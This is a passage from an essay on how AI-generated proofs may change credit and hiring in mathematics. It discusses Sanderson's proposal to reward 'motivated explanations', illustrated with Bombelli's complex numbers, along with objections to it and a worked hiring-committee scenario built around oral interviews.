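*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI was more novel and more cited than other research, but that the results depended heavily on how scientists used it. Work that adapted AI creatively to a field did especially well on some of these measures. Individual papers could be original even if many of them crowd into the same few areas.

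Neither study provides much evidence about AI that proves theorems. Hao and colleagues left out mathematics and computer science. The most common methods in their data included principal component analysis, a statistical technique more than a century old. A biologist who uses it still has to think about what the output means.

### Credit for explanations

If solving a problem no longer shows that anyone understands more, mathematicians need to reward something else. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) suggests giving "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have had. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, admits that the proposal could look self-serving. But he means any work, however technical, that mainly answers the question "how would you think of that?", rather than popularisation.

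A proof can begin with a definition without explaining where it came from, as long as each step follows from the last. A motivated explanation should introduce a new idea only after the reader has seen the problem it solves. It may start with a wrong idea and correct it, and it should make clear why the theorem was worth stating.

A textbook can introduce complex numbers, for example, by defining a number i whose square is −1. A motivated explanation might begin instead with the equation x³ = 15x + 4, which has the solution x = 4. Sixteenth-century Italians had a formula for such equations, but here it requires the square root of −121, which seems to make no sense. Rafael Bombelli calculated with such roots as if they were ordinary numbers, and they cancelled out to leave 4. A reader who has seen this will already know why anyone would want i when the textbook defines it.

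Sanderson's practical test is to ask of each new idea whether it is clear where it came from. People won't always agree on the answer, and he accepts that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations". He thinks mathematicians already value these explanations but give too little credit for writing them. Gowers spent about half his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, which is full of them, and said that people with a Fields Medal feel freer to take on such projects.

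Litt has the most serious objection to remedies of this kind. He thinks it is unwise to reward exposition, building theories and asking questions, where AI is arguably still worse than people, because models improve much faster than universities change their rules. Doğan likewise asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proofs and stay bad at everything else. A committee that gave credit for written explanations could soon have the same trouble with them that it now has with theorems.

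Etingof and Gerovitch's proposal avoids much of this problem. They want universities to rely more on talks, discussion and oral exams, and less on papers alone. A conversation tests what the person in the room understands, however good AI becomes at writing. This would change what committees look for but wouldn't necessarily make the job more attractive. One survey respondent doubted that a job reduced to digesting machine proofs would be very pleasant.

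### A hiring committee tries it

Suppose a department has one permanent post, 300 applicants and a committee of four. Each applicant sends a two-page explanation of one result, which may be the applicant's own, another person's or an AI's. Two committee members read each explanation separately, list its new ideas, and mark whether the text shows where each idea came from.

Suppose a committee is comparing two applicants. The first has 20 recent papers, most of them written with AI and checked in Lean. In two pages about a proof she chose, she explains two of its five new ideas. The second has three papers and writes about a machine's proof that also uses five ideas. He explains four and shows that the fifth is unnecessary. The committee gives the first applicant credit for correct results, but it has better evidence that the second understands what he is writing about.

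Either applicant could have asked an AI to write the two pages, so the committee invites 12 people to talk about their results for an hour and answer questions for another. The most useful questions change the problem slightly. After an applicant explains Gowers's table, for example, a committee member might ask what happens with the powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8, 16). Their differences are 1, 2, 4, 8, which is the same sequence again, so they never become constant. An applicant who has only memorised the rule may get stuck, but one who understands it will say that each round of differences lowers the power by one, from cubes to squares and so on. In the powers of two, the exponent keeps growing, so there is no fixed power to lower.

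The first stage takes 100 hours of the committee's time at ten minutes per reader, and the 12 interviews take another 96. That is about 49 hours for each member, which is a lot, but not absurd for a colleague who may stay for 30 years.

The bigger risk is unfairness, because a conversation leaves more room than a list of theorems for prejudice about an applicant's accent, confidence or sex. Pachter's examples suggest that mathematicians shouldn't trust themselves too much to be fair. The committee could reduce the risk by asking everyone the same kinds of questions, marking the answers separately, and agreeing beforehand how to combine the marks. The research on clinical prediction suggests that this last step would also improve its choices.

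Some mathematicians expect hiring to move in this direction anyway. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) predicts that hiring committees will eventually stop valuing work that machines do easily. It counts people who understand an AI's solution and help others understand it as contributors to the mathematics. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) predicts that committees will want people who communicate well and have added to human understanding, even if what they explain came from an AI. It jokingly calls this prediction the "Hiring Value Theorem" and notes that everyone will be able to check it after a few hiring seasons by looking at who got the jobs.
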